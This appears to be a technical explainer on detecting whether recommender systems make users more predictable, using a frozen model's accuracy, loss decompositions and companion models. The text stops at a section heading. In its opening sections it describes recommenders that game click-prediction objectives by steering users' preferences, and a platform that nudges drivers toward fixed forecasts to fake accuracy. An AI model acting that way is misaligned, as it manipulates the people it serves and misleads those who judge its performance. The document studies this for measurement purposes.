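# Using a frozen model's accuracy to test whether users are being made more predictable

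## The claim that AI makes users predictable, and the idea behind the test

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products a person sees online, and most do this by predicting what that person will click on. Such a system can predict well because its model of people is good, or because its users have become easier to predict. One way to test whether users have become more predictable is to train a model of their behaviour once, never update it, and keep scoring it against what users choose in later months. If its accuracy rises, something about the users or the data must have changed, because the model has learned nothing new.

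Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known version of the worry behind this test in *Human Compatible* (2019). He was writing about the algorithms that select content on social media, which typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item the system presents. Russell thinks the way to do this is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people things they already like. A more predictable user clicks more reliably and so brings in more revenue. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. On his account, the algorithm learns to alter its environment, in this case the user's mind, to increase its reward, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

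In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Zach Freitas-Groff, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as zdgroff (2021), accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change preferences to make users more predictable, but doubted that any existing system did. Doing so looked hard, because noise would swamp the gain, as would the much larger gain from showing people what they would click on anyway. Freitas-Groff also separated preferences from information, since someone who discovers a YouTube channel may click quite predictably on its later videos without any change in preferences. A commenter offered a simpler explanation of the political effects, that people click on extreme content and so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them. Another defended Russell, arguing that the pressure he described follows if preferences are malleable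 and the algorithms are strong enough to pick up on that. Both conditions are empirical, and nobody in the discussion offered a measurement of either.

Russell has conceded much of this. In an interview with the World Economic Forum after his BBC Reith Lectures, he said that the companies hold the relevant data, that the outside analyses are suggestive but "not conclusive", and that the claim about manipulation rests on mathematical models he and his colleagues built. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he states firmly that such algorithms will learn to make people more predictable in their clicking, but says only that this "may be contributing" to polarisation. Researchers have gathered more evidence since, but the original argument was based on incentives, so it depends first on whether the incentive exists.

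### Why the incentive exists

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender whose owners judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve by making better predictions, or by changing the distribution of users so that clicks are easier to predict. They call the second route auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm's own behaviour causes. A crash predictor trained on summer data also faces a distributional shift when the roads are snowy, but that shift is not auto-induced because the predictor did not cause the snow. Auto-induced shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm helps drivers avoid the crashes it predicts. The distribution of users can change because some kinds of user leave, making the remaining audience easier to predict, or because the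 same users stay and develop different interests.

They say an incentive is present whenever a behaviour would raise the score, whether or not the algorithm finds that behaviour. They call the incentive hidden if the learner would not pick up the behaviour even with ample training. To see what makes a model act on a hidden incentive, they built a very small prediction problem in which a model must guess two numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each if the model isn't trying to influence them. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other on the next step, so a model can give up some accuracy now and gain it back later. Models trained with ordinary gradient training almost never did this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a model side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies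 of the best. With large populations, the models often did sacrifice accuracy in this way, even though the loss function had not changed.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service in which seeing a topic in the top position always raises a user's interest in it, and users return more or less often depending on how much the top story interests them. Across 20 trials, population-based training reached higher accuracy sooner, and it changed users' interests and the make-up of the audience faster. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. The simulation shows that where a recommender can influence users, a change in the training procedure can be enough to make it exploit that influence, with no change in what its designers asked for. It does not test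 whether real readers are so easily influenced, because Krueger and colleagues wrote the users' response into the simulation.

A prediction is called performative when it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the research on such predictions. Suppose a video service, the example used from here on, predicts that a viewer will like a documentary about cycling and therefore puts it at the top of her screen. She is now more likely to watch it, partly because it is at the top. Traffic forecasts can make themselves less accurate, since drivers who hear that a road is clear will fill it. A predictor can score well by finding patterns in what people already do or by changing what they do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering.

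How much steering would a perfectly calculating predictor do? Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, solved the smallest version of the problem exactly. The outcome is a yes or a no, such as whether the viewer watches the documentary. The predictor issues a probability f and pays a squared-error loss, (f − z)², where z is 1 if she watches and 0 if she does not. (The paper shifts both values down by a half, for convenience.) If the true probability of watching is q, the expected loss is

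(f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is the uncertainty of the outcome itself, which is greatest when q is one half and vanishes when the viewer is certain to watch or certain not to. A weather forecaster can do nothing about the second term. Here the forecast pulls the outcome towards itself:

q = αf + (1 − α)s,

where s is the probability that she would have watched without any influence and α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull.

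For example, if s is 70 per cent and α is 0.3, an honest forecast of 70 per cent leaves her probability of watching at 70 per cent, for an expected loss of 0.21. The forecast that minimises the loss is 85 per cent. It raises her true probability of watching to 74.5 per cent, so it is off by more than ten points, but the expected loss still falls to 0.201 because the drop in her uncertainty reduces the loss by more than the error adds. Once α reaches one half, the best forecast is 0 or 100 per cent for anyone whose initial probability is not exactly 50 per cent.

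Tsoy and colleagues compare a predictor that allows for its own influence with a naive one that reports the last average it observed. When outcomes move towards forecasts, the naive predictor causes no lasting change in the outcome, while the other changes it permanently. When outcomes move away from forecasts, as with traffic, the naive predictor disturbs the outcome more. So the incentive is to keep uncertainty low, which does not always mean interfering more. If people adapt only after the forecast is scored, a predictor that counts one period's loss has no incentive to steer, and the incentive appears only when later losses count too. The small prediction problem that Krueger and colleagues built has the same structure, in which a sacrifice now brings a reward later.

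The model assumes a yes-or-no outcome and a response that is linear in the forecast. Its main results also assume that the predictor is given how people respond, though in simulations where a learner had to learn this, predictions settled near the same values. The incentive follows mathematically from these assumptions, but how strongly it affects real people using a real recommender can't be derived.

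### What freezing the model removes

Freitas-Groff suggested testing this by exposing one group of people to a recommender and another group to none, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first group has become more predictable. A commenter correctly objected that this would prove nothing about the algorithm's "intentions". The same is true of the frozen model, because both approaches measure only whether predictability has changed.

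Suppose the video service retrains its model every week, and over a year the share of viewing choices it predicts correctly rises from 30 to 36 per cent. The weekly score doesn't separate the possible causes: the model may have learned more about viewers, the viewers may have changed, or the data may have changed because the service now records or offers different choices.

Standard practice does not separate changes in the model from changes in users' choices. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2025) describes how researchers collect a set of interactions between users and items, train a model on part of it and test the model on the rest. Testing on this held-out data, which the model did not see in training, stops a model from earning credit for memorising. But such a test gives only a snapshot, while live services retrain often.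 Comparing this year's snapshot with last year's means comparing two different models on two different sets of choices.

Notation from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner makes the remedy plain. They write a model's expected loss as Risk(θ, D), where θ stands for the model's parameters and D for the distribution of data it faces. Under weekly retraining both change between one measurement and the next. A frozen predictor is a model of user behaviour whose weights, input features and scoring code stay as they were on a start date. Its parameters remain at their starting value θ₀, so the change in its loss by month t is

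Risk(θ₀, Dₜ) − Risk(θ₀, D₀),

and all of that change comes from the data. The change over time in a frozen predictor's score, on choices people made after its training, is its accuracy drift. Induced predictability is something more specific: a rise in how predictable people's choices are that the AI system they use has caused. Accuracy drift is what the test measures and induced predictability is what its users would like to infer. The gap between them is wide, because D also moves with the seasons, the catalogue and the mix of subscribers, and because a model's loss reflects both the uncertainty of people's choices and the model's own errors about them.

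The closest formal precedent is Shmueli and Tafti's *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020). They imagine a platform that wants to sell an insurer its forecasts of risky driving. The platform predicts how much each driver in a sample will use its app while driving a week from now, and fixes those predictions. During the week it adjusts each driver's notifications to push their behaviour towards the forecast. On the seventh day the insurer sees impressively small errors, though the model is no better than it was and some drivers have become more dangerous. Shmueli and Tafti cite Russell and say that they offer no new evidence that any platform does this. Their platform also knows the forecasts and aims at them, which the deployed system in a frozen-predictor test may be unable to do. A recommender without access to the frozen predictor will raise the predictor's accuracy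 only if users happen to move towards patterns the predictor already captured.

### What has to stay fixed

The definitions of the input features have to stay fixed along with the weights, which is harder than freezing the weights alone. If one feature is a similarity score between videos, and the service computes it with a model that it retrains every week, then the supposedly frozen predictor receives new information every week. The values of the features will still change as a viewer's history grows, but the method of calculating them has to stay the same.

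The same goes for preprocessing, the steps that turn raw logs into inputs. These include the rule that separates one viewing session from the next, the filter that removes automated accounts, and the table that assigns videos to genres. A better filter introduced in June could raise that month's score even if users' behavior hadn't changed.

The candidate list, the set of videos from which the predictor must pick the viewer's choice, also has to be frozen. Picking one title out of ten is easier than picking one out of a thousand, so a shrinking list can raise accuracy by itself. The size of the list can also distort measures meant to describe users rather than models. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) reports tests on synthetic data in which the number of candidate items varied while the true ceiling on accuracy stayed constant. Estimates of predictability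 based on Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, still drifted markedly. Freezing the list creates another problem, because the service will add videos that are not on it. The scoring code, the last item to freeze, must therefore contain a rule for choices outside the list, along with the metric and the treatment of ties. Analysts have to write that rule before they see the results.

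Freezing the predictor does not hold constant two things that shape the data. The first is the choice set, the options a viewer could pick from when she chose. The service may hold ten thousand videos, but if her screen shows twenty and she does not search, she chooses among twenty. The second is the logging policy, the rule the deployed system (the recommender or assistant that people interact with) used to decide what to show, and therefore which choices could be recorded. If the service starts showing mostly thrillers, its logs will contain mostly choices of thrillers. A frozen predictor that was always good at predicting choices of thrillers will then score better, even if no viewer's tastes have changed.

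### A passive probe or the system itself

The test comes in two versions, and the same number means something different in each.

In one version of the test, the frozen predictor is a passive probe. Every night the service runs the day's choices through it and stores the score. No viewer sees its predictions, and they don't affect what appears on any screen. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recall a distinction that the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew in 1954 between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which can alter events. A passive probe makes private predictions, so it cannot have caused any change it registers. It can also run beside a deployed system that is still learning, which is the kind of system Russell was worried about. The weakness is that the deployed system changes what it shows as it learns, so the logging policy changes while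 the probe is running.

In the other version, the frozen predictor is itself the deployed system, and its predictions are public. It predicts that the viewer will like the cycling documentary and puts it first, and the prediction counts as correct when she watches it. This inflates the score but does not by itself make it rise over time. If the top position adds as much to a video's chances in December as it did in January, the score stays high and flat. An upward trend requires an effect that accumulates, such as a viewer's growing habit of taking whatever comes first, or a taste for cycling that each documentary strengthens. The logging policy, the rule for choosing screens, also stays fixed in this version, though the screens still vary as viewers' histories lengthen.

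A frozen recommender is less suited to testing Russell's claim, however, because it can keep using the methods of influence it acquired before the start date but cannot discover new ones from users' reactions. A rise in its score would suggest that users adapt to a recommender even after it has stopped learning from them. The passive probe is the better test of whether a recommender that is still learning makes its users more predictable.

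## What a frozen model's score measures

Because the model is frozen, any change in its score comes from the data, but two different changes in the data can improve the score. Viewers' choices may have become less uncertain, or they may have moved closer to the probabilities the model was already giving. If the score is log loss, the change in score is exactly the sum of these two effects.

For each choice, log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the viewer picked. If the frozen predictor gave the cycling documentary 70 per cent and the only alternative 30 per cent, its loss is 0.357 when she watches the documentary and 1.204 when she doesn't. Lower is better, so improvement shows up as a falling number. (Accuracy, the plain share of correct guesses, ignores how confident the model was and can follow a different trend.)

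### Uncertainty plus mismatch

Let x stand for everything the frozen predictor takes as input when a viewer chooses, such as her history, the hour and the titles on her screen. Let p(y | x) be the true probability, in month t, that a viewer in situation x picks option y, and let m(y | x) be the probability that the frozen predictor gives. Only p can change from month to month. The expected loss in situation x is

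−Σ p(y | x) ln m(y | x),

where the sum runs over the options. Adding and subtracting Σ p(y | x) ln p(y | x) turns this into

−Σ p(y | x) ln p(y | x) + Σ p(y | x) ln [p(y | x) / m(y | x)].

Averaging over all the situations that viewers were in during month t gives

Lₜ = Hₜ + Mₜ.

Hₜ is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about a choice given the model's inputs. Mₜ is the mismatch, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra loss the model incurs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities equal the true ones. No method using the same inputs can bring the expected loss below the entropy, so better modelling reduces only the mismatch. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) gives the same short proof for forecasting in general. The squared-error formula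 that Tsoy and colleagues used has the same form, with (f − q)² as the mismatch and q(1 − q) as the uncertainty.

The identity still holds when people react to the predictor, which matters if the frozen predictor is also the deployed system. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) splits a classifier's loss in this way after people have adapted to the classifier, averaging both terms over the adapted population.

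Only Hₜ measures predictability in the ordinary sense, and it depends on the model's inputs. Suppose half of all viewers pick documentaries over dramas 90 per cent of the time, and the other half 10 per cent of the time. The entropy is 0.325 if the model's inputs separate the two groups, but 0.693 if they don't, because each viewer then appears equally likely to pick either genre. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) uses an example with these probabilities to show that a model can give everyone 50 per cent and be perfectly calibrated (its probabilities match the observed frequencies), yet miss everything that distinguishes the groups. Uncertainty is irreducible only relative to what the analyst observes. If viewers start watching at fixed hours and the frozen model does not take the hour as an input, Hₜ may not change at all.

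### Three viewers

The score gives only the sum of the two terms, and that sum can mislead in either direction. In the table below, a viewer chooses between the cycling documentary (A) and a drama (B).

| What happens | Model's probability of A | Viewer's true probability of A | Loss | Entropy | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer moves towards the model | 0.7 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.696 → 0.611 | 0.673 → 0.611 | 0.023 → 0 |
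| Viewer settles on the other option | 0.7 | 0.6 → 0.1 | 0.696 → 1.119 | 0.673 → 0.325 | 0.023 → 0.794 |
| Viewer becomes less settled | 0.3 | 0.9 → 0.6 | 1.119 → 0.865 | 0.325 → 0.673 | 0.794 → 0.192 |

The viewer whose chance of choosing the documentary rises from 60 to 70 per cent has become more predictable, and the loss correctly falls, though about a quarter of the fall occurs because her habits now match the frozen predictor's 70 per cent forecast. The viewer whose chance of choosing it drops from 60 to 10 per cent has become far more predictable, since anyone who knows her new habits can bet on the drama and be right nine times in ten. The test misses this change because the predictor still gives the documentary 70 per cent, so its loss rises by more than half. The viewer whose chance of choosing the drama drops from 90 to 60 per cent has become harder to predict, but the test gives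 a false alarm: the loss falls because the predictor was badly wrong about her at first and is now less wrong.

Loss and entropy can diverge because they respond differently to the same change in the viewer's probability of choosing A. With the model fixed, the expected loss is linear in that probability. If the model gives A 70 per cent, each ten-point rise in her probability of choosing A lowers the expected loss by 0.085, wherever she starts. Entropy follows a curve that peaks when she is equally likely to pick either option. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives the same contrast for all strictly proper scores, on which a forecaster does best only by reporting the true probabilities.

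The slope of the line depends on how far the model's probability is from one half. At 50 per cent the line is flat and the loss stays at 0.693 whatever the viewer does, so the test cannot detect change in viewers about whom the model was undecided. The test also understates change that goes past the model's prediction. If the viewer at 70 per cent carries on to 95, her entropy falls by 0.412 but the loss falls by only 0.212, because the model still predicts 70.

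The starting mismatch, M₀, limits false alarms. Mismatch cannot be negative, so entropy in month t is at most Lₜ, while entropy on the start date was L₀ − M₀. If the loss falls by more than M₀, entropy must have fallen by at least the excess. The viewer who moved from 60 to 70 per cent passes this check, because the loss fell by 0.085 and the starting mismatch was 0.023. The false alarm in the table depended on a starting mismatch of 0.794, which would be a poor result for a freshly trained model. There is no similar limit on how much real predictability the test can miss.

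So the frozen predictor detects movement towards choices that it already rated likely. This suits self-fulfilling predictions like the one about the cycling documentary, but it suits Russell's worry less well, because there is no particular reason to expect a model trained before a user's preferences changed to have rated the new choices likely. Someone who used to watch a bit of everything and now watches only one kind of political commentary may resemble the viewer who dropped from 60 to 10 per cent. An analyst who relied on the frozen score alone would conclude that this person had become harder to predict.

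### Adding a companion model

Separating the two terms takes a second model. A companion model has the same design as the frozen predictor, but the analyst trains a new one from scratch on each month's choices and scores it on held-out choices from the same month. Its loss is

Cₜ = Hₜ + eₜ,

where eₜ is the companion's own mismatch, which should be small because the companion has learned from current data. If eₜ stays roughly constant, changes in Cₜ follow changes in entropy. The gap Lₜ − Cₜ estimates how much worse the frozen predictor's mismatch is than the companion's. If many viewers drop from 60 to 10 per cent, the frozen loss rises to 1.119 while the companion's falls towards 0.325, and the analyst can see that people have become more predictable in a direction the old model did not anticipate. In the false alarm, the companion's loss rises while the frozen loss falls.

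Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) used a similar pairing in *Mind the Gap* to study how language models go out of date. They trained one model on news up to September 2017, and another of the same design on the same amount of text, which also covered 2018 and 2019. They then tested both on the same articles from those two years. The older model had the higher perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss per word), at 22.45 against 21.11 on the smaller of two news collections and 21.33 against 18.38 on the larger. On both, the gap widened as the test articles got further from the older model's training period. The newer model was a weaker reference than a fresh monthly companion would be, since only 6 per cent of its training text in the smaller collection, and 35 per cent in the larger, came from the test years.

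Lazaridou and colleagues compared the models month by month because they considered the older model's raw score an "unreliable" measure of ageing. Some months had longer documents, which raise perplexity, and comparing two models on the same month largely cancels this effect. This worked for them because they were interested in the mismatch, but anyone looking for induced predictability is interested in the entropy. They have to use the trend in the companion's own loss, Cₜ, where differences between months don't cancel. Cₜ falls if a month happens to contain easier choices.

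The companions also need equal amounts of training data. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, retrained reference models from scratch at seven cut-off dates between 2013 and 2024 and gave the later ones more text. That suited their question of whether low-compute updates can match full retraining. But a series of companions built that way could show a falling loss because each had more training data than the last. An experiment by Lavoura and colleagues on book reviews gives an idea of the size of this effect. They trained recommenders on one or two years of data and measured how often the right book appeared among the top 20 suggestions. For two of the three algorithms, the second year of data improved predictions of held-out choices from the first year, by 3.8 percentage points in the larger case. The choices were the same in both tests, but the models had more data in the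 second, including some from after those choices were made.

A companion can also mislead because it finds only the patterns that its design can represent. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a version of entropy as the lowest expected log loss that any model in a given family can reach. Restricting the family can only raise this entropy. The paper's example is an encrypted message, which contains as much information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Suppose viewers fall into a strict habit of alternating comedies and dramas. Their choices are now almost certain, but a companion whose design ignores the order of past titles will not find the pattern, and its loss will barely move. A companion's loss can also fall while the true entropy stays the same, if people swap a complicated habit for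 a simple one. For a question about a particular kind of recommender, the lower loss may be the right answer, since the recommender can now predict people it could not predict before.

In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) use this definition to compare datasets. They train the same model design on each one and compare the losses on held-out examples. They also train a second model with the inputs blanked out, to measure how much the inputs help. The companion method makes the first comparison with months instead of datasets, and the second model would be worth adding to it. Suppose that, in the earlier example of viewers who pick documentaries 90 or 10 per cent of the time, the second group comes to share the first group's taste. The loss of a companion that uses viewing histories stays at 0.325, while the loss of one without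 them falls from 0.693 to 0.325. That loss falls because viewers have become more alike, even though none of them has become more predictable to a system that uses their history.

A more ordinary problem is too little data. The error bounds that Xu and colleagues prove typically shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. Errors can differ even with equal amounts of data, because complicated habits take more examples to learn than simple ones. Catt also warns that re-estimating predictability after an abrupt change may require a lot of data from after the change. Overtraining can also worsen the loss. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained language models for ten passes over the same data, accuracy on held-out examples fell only slightly, but log loss worsened much more, because the models gave correct answers lower probabilities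 long before they started getting them wrong. An analyst can check for a shortage of data by also training each companion on half of the month's data. If the loss is still substantially lower with the full month, the companion needs more data.

Even a well-trained companion's loss is only an upper bound on entropy, and the difference between two upper bounds is not itself a bound, as McAllester and Stratos (2018) point out in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. If the companion's loss falls from 0.60 in January to 0.50 in June, entropy in June is at most 0.50, give or take sampling error. But entropy may have been just as low in January, if a better model would have reached 0.50 then too. Collecting more logs does not settle this, because a detailed viewing history hardly ever occurs twice, so the data cannot rule out a richer rule that would have predicted the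 choice. For the same reason, nobody can certify that M₀ was small, though a better model can show that it was larger than it seemed.

McAllester and Stratos still favour estimating information from differences between such losses, a method that did better than the established alternatives in their synthetic experiments. It is safer to train companions of several designs and sizes, and to trust a trend in entropy only if it appears in most of them.

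### Changed situations and changed choices

Entropy and mismatch are both averages over the situations viewers were in, so either can change because the situations changed. Suppose the frozen predictor's loss is 0.4 on weeknights, when people mostly continue a series, and 0.8 at weekends, when they look for something new. In January half of all choices fall on weeknights, and the average loss is 0.6. By June three quarters do, and the average loss is 0.5. The score has improved even though people choose the same way on weeknights and at weekends as they did before. It would have improved by the same amount if half of all choices had still fallen on weeknights and the weekend loss had dropped to 0.6.

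Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to tell these apart. Their concern was models that get worse when moved to a new setting, but the arithmetic works equally well for improvements. Write R_Jan(x) and R_Jun(x) for the fixed model's average loss in situation x in each month, and let S be a shared distribution, made up of situations that are common in both. Then the change in loss from January to June is

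(E_S[R_Jan] − E_Jan[R_Jan]) + (E_S[R_Jun] − E_S[R_Jan]) + (E_Jun[R_Jun] − E_S[R_Jun]),

where E_S, E_Jan and E_Jun are averages over the shared, January and June situations. The middle bracket compares the two months over identical situations, and so measures changed choices. The outer brackets hold behaviour constant and vary the mix of situations. In the weeknight example the outer brackets are −0.057 and −0.043, the middle one is zero, and the analyst learns that the whole improvement came from when people watched.

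Nobody can sample from S directly, so Cai and colleagues reach it by reweighting:

1. Pool equal numbers of situations from January and June, leaving out what the viewers chose.
2. Train a classifier to estimate the probability π(x) that a situation came from June.
3. Weight each January choice by π(x) and each June choice by 1 − π(x), then compute the average loss for each month with these weights.

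A January situation that almost never occurs in June gets a weight near zero, and situations that the classifier cannot place count for most.

Their main example is a model that predicts whether people have a job. They trained it on census data from West Virginia, where it was right 70 per cent of the time, and applied it in Maryland, where it was right 61 per cent. A changed relation between people's recorded characteristics and employment accounted for 6.3 percentage points of the drop, and a different mix of characteristics accounted for about 2 points. The standard error on each figure was around one point, so with that much data the method could not have attributed a very small change to either cause.

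The example also shows that "the same situation" means only that the recorded data are the same. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left education out of the model's inputs. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, and education affects employment, so people who looked identical in the data differed in their chances of having a job. When the researchers trained a new model on West Virginia data that included education, its accuracy in Maryland was 70 per cent. A video service would make the same mistake if many viewers began sharing their accounts with children. The recorded situation, nine o'clock on a Saturday with a certain history, would be the same as before, and the service would conclude that choices in that situation had changed.

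A related difficulty is that a viewer's history is partly a product of her tastes. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, construct two cases in which a model that predicts y from x suffers exactly the same change in loss. In the first, y shifts and x follows, while the reverse happens in the second. The cases have different explanations, but an analyst can't tell from the numbers alone which case applies, so the method requires the analyst to supply a diagram of what causes what. If a viewer's taste for thrillers grows, it changes both what she picks tonight and the history that serves as an input next month. The split then counts part of a change in taste as a change in situations. A change in situations can also result from the service's influence. A service that starts the next episode automatically influences people by putting them in easily predicted situations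 more often, even if they behave in those situations as they always did.

A finer split helps with some of this. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) divides the inputs into baseline characteristics and everything else, and gives confidence intervals for each part. For the video service, the baseline could be a subscriber's age and country, and the rest her history and the time of day. The analyst could then distinguish a change in who subscribes from a change in the situations of similar subscribers. The paper compares its method to the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists use to divide a pay gap between two groups into a part due to differences in characteristics, such as schooling, and a part due to different pay for the same characteristics.

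The classifier's weights can also be applied to the companion models' losses. If the weighted losses fall over shared situations, choices have become less uncertain in circumstances that the model's inputs do not distinguish. Of the quantities in this scheme, this fall is the closest to what Russell's claim describes, but only a comparison with people whom the system did not influence can show that the system caused the fall.

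The split is valid only if the two periods overlap, as Cai and colleagues state, and a video service can easily lack that overlap. By June, viewing histories contain titles that did not exist in January, so a classifier given the titles will separate the months almost perfectly. Nearly every weight then goes to zero, and the estimate depends on a few unusual viewers. Including the calendar date as an input has the same effect. The method allows a coarser description of situations for the split, such as genre and hour instead of title. This makes the months overlap, but each category then covers a wider range of circumstances, and any change in the mix within a category counts as a change in what people choose.

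## Model ageing, longer histories and changing samples

A frozen model's accuracy will change even if the recommender influences nobody. It usually falls, because a model trained in January has no data on a series released in May. But some ordinary changes raise it: viewers build up longer histories, erratic viewers cancel their subscriptions, and those who stay settle into routines.

### How fast frozen models age

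In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues proposed a measure of how quickly language models go out of date. They kept the test set fixed and varied the period of the training data. Scoring one model on several periods, as the frozen-predictor test does, would have mixed the model's ageing with differences in how hard each period was to predict.

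S(t′→t) is the score that a model trained on period t′ gets on period t. The model's shortfall is how far this falls below S(t→t), the score of a model trained on the test period itself. Luu and colleagues count the shortfall as negative if the training data came before the test period and positive if they came after. For each test period, they fit a straight line to the shortfalls from all training periods, and the average slope of these lines is the temporal degradation score. For classifiers that guess a US politician's party from a tweet, the score was 7.72 points a year on the F1 scale, which runs to 100 and combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right. For classifiers that guess a star rating from the text of a Yelp review, it was 0.26.

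Recent work uses the same subtraction. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate language model on each year of web text and measured the excess loss L(s, t) − L(t, t), where s is the training year and t the test year. The excess loss grew smoothly with the distance between the years, and faster when the training year came first, as it always does for a frozen predictor. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that predict suicide attempts, reporting the older model's loss of accuracy relative to a model from the target year. All these measures correspond to the gap between a frozen predictor and its companion, so they track mismatch and leave out changes in how predictable people are.

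Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, define decay as a model's score on the period it was trained through minus its average score on later periods, which is accuracy drift with the sign reversed. Models that guess a person's sex from American yearbook photographs lost between 7 and 14 points of accuracy. Models that sort scientific papers by subject mostly lost about 3 points of AUC (the probability that a model ranks a positive case above a negative one, where 50 per cent is chance). On the yearbook photographs, the models that scored highest on the period they were trained through also lost the most. An analyst who chooses the most accurate model as a frozen predictor may therefore pick one that loses accuracy quickly.

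Models of what people buy can age much faster. In *HORIZON*, Goel, Chitale and colleagues (2026) trained recommenders on Amazon reviews from before 2020 and tested them on choices from before and after that date. Their score, out of 100, rewards placing the right product near the top of a list of ten. SASRec, a widely used model, scored 25.2 on the earlier choices and about 2.9 on later choices by users in its training data. It scored 17.8 on earlier choices by new users, so moving to a later period lowered its score more than moving to new users did. Goel and colleagues attribute the drop over time to new products, because the models identify each item only by a number and cannot relate a new one to items in their training data.

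*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), a study of language models and online forums, reports that the AUC of a classifier trained only once fell in a year from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Retraining the classifier every quarter kept its AUC mostly between 0.65 and 0.70.

But some models hardly age. *A Rolling-Window Framework for Churn Prediction and Behavioral Driver Identification* (2026) took a model that predicted which customers would stop booking and applied it to a later period without retraining it. The model was still right 83 per cent of the time, with an AUC of 0.911. By contrast, a model in *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) that predicted which mobile subscribers would leave met its targets for only two monthly windows. In the second window it caught about as many leavers as before, but many more of its warnings were false,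 and the usual indicators of changing data did not explain why.

So unchanged accuracy is not evidence that the system has no influence. Suppose ageing alone would lower the accuracy of the video service's frozen predictor from 30 per cent to 26 over a year, and the recommender's influence on viewers adds four points. Accuracy would stay at 30 per cent, and the score would not reveal the influence. An analyst can't correct for this with a published rate of decay, because those rates range from almost nothing to total collapse.

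There is also no reliable way to build a predictor that doesn't age. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tried to build future models by averaging or extrapolating the parameters of past ones, without access to future data. No method consistently beat using the latest model. In their example, a news model from January 2012 had 30 per cent higher perplexity on later months than one updated monthly. The analyst therefore has to measure ageing directly, on a control group that the system does not influence.

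### Scores over the life of a dataset

Recommender scores vary a good deal as a dataset grows, for reasons that have little to do with a model's age. Scheidt and Beel (2021), in *Time-dependent Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, tested six standard algorithms on ten datasets of ratings from MovieLens, Netflix, Amazon and Yelp. They divided each dataset into monthly or yearly steps. At each step they took all ratings up to that date, held out the last 20 per cent of each user's ratings for testing, and trained and tuned the algorithms from scratch on the rest.

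Scores changed over time in 90 per cent of the datasets, and the ranking of the algorithms changed in 60 per cent. On Netflix, the typical error in predicting a star rating fell from 1.09–1.24 stars in 1998 to 0.86–0.93 in 2005. On Amazon's toys and games, a ranking score fell from an initial 0.02–0.09 to 0.01 or less by 2014. On the largest MovieLens dataset, the error grew from 1996 until about 2001 and then shrank. A researcher would have concluded that film-goers were becoming harder to predict if they measured only the first period, and easier if they measured only the second.

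Scheidt and Beel retrained their models at every step, so their results don't show how a frozen predictor behaves. The improvement on Netflix may come entirely from the growing amount of training data, which is a reminder that companion models need equal amounts of it.

*A Replication & Reproduction of "Time-dependent Evaluation of Recommender Systems"* (Kühn and Wunderlich, 2025), a student project at the University of Siegen, repeated Scheidt and Beel's work on three of the original datasets and added five datasets and three algorithms. Scores changed over time in all five new datasets, and mostly fell. One of the original datasets now had 583,933 ratings, where Scheidt and Beel had reported 135,000, so the repeat was not exact. Scheidt and Beel had found that scores were steadier on larger datasets, but Kühn and Wunderlich did not find this consistently. Their most erratic dataset had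 about 90,000 ratings, while one with 16,200 was fairly stable.

A frozen model's accuracy can also rise from one period to the next. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on questions about news articles and on predicting which papers a scientific article cites. Both models did better on later news articles but worse on later scientific articles. The news questions stop in 2020, years before the models existed, so the models cannot have influenced the articles.

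Changes in the sample can affect a model's score within a few days. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, trained models of advertising clicks on five days of traffic from October 2014 and scored them on the next four. Log loss was lower on the third and fourth of those days than on the first, even though the models were older by then. Much of the difference came from the click rate, which fell from 18.1 per cent on the first day to 15.2 per cent on the third. Predicting the day's click rate for every ad would have given a log loss of 0.472 on the first day and 0.427 on the third, because rarer clicks leave less uncertainty.

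### Longer viewing histories

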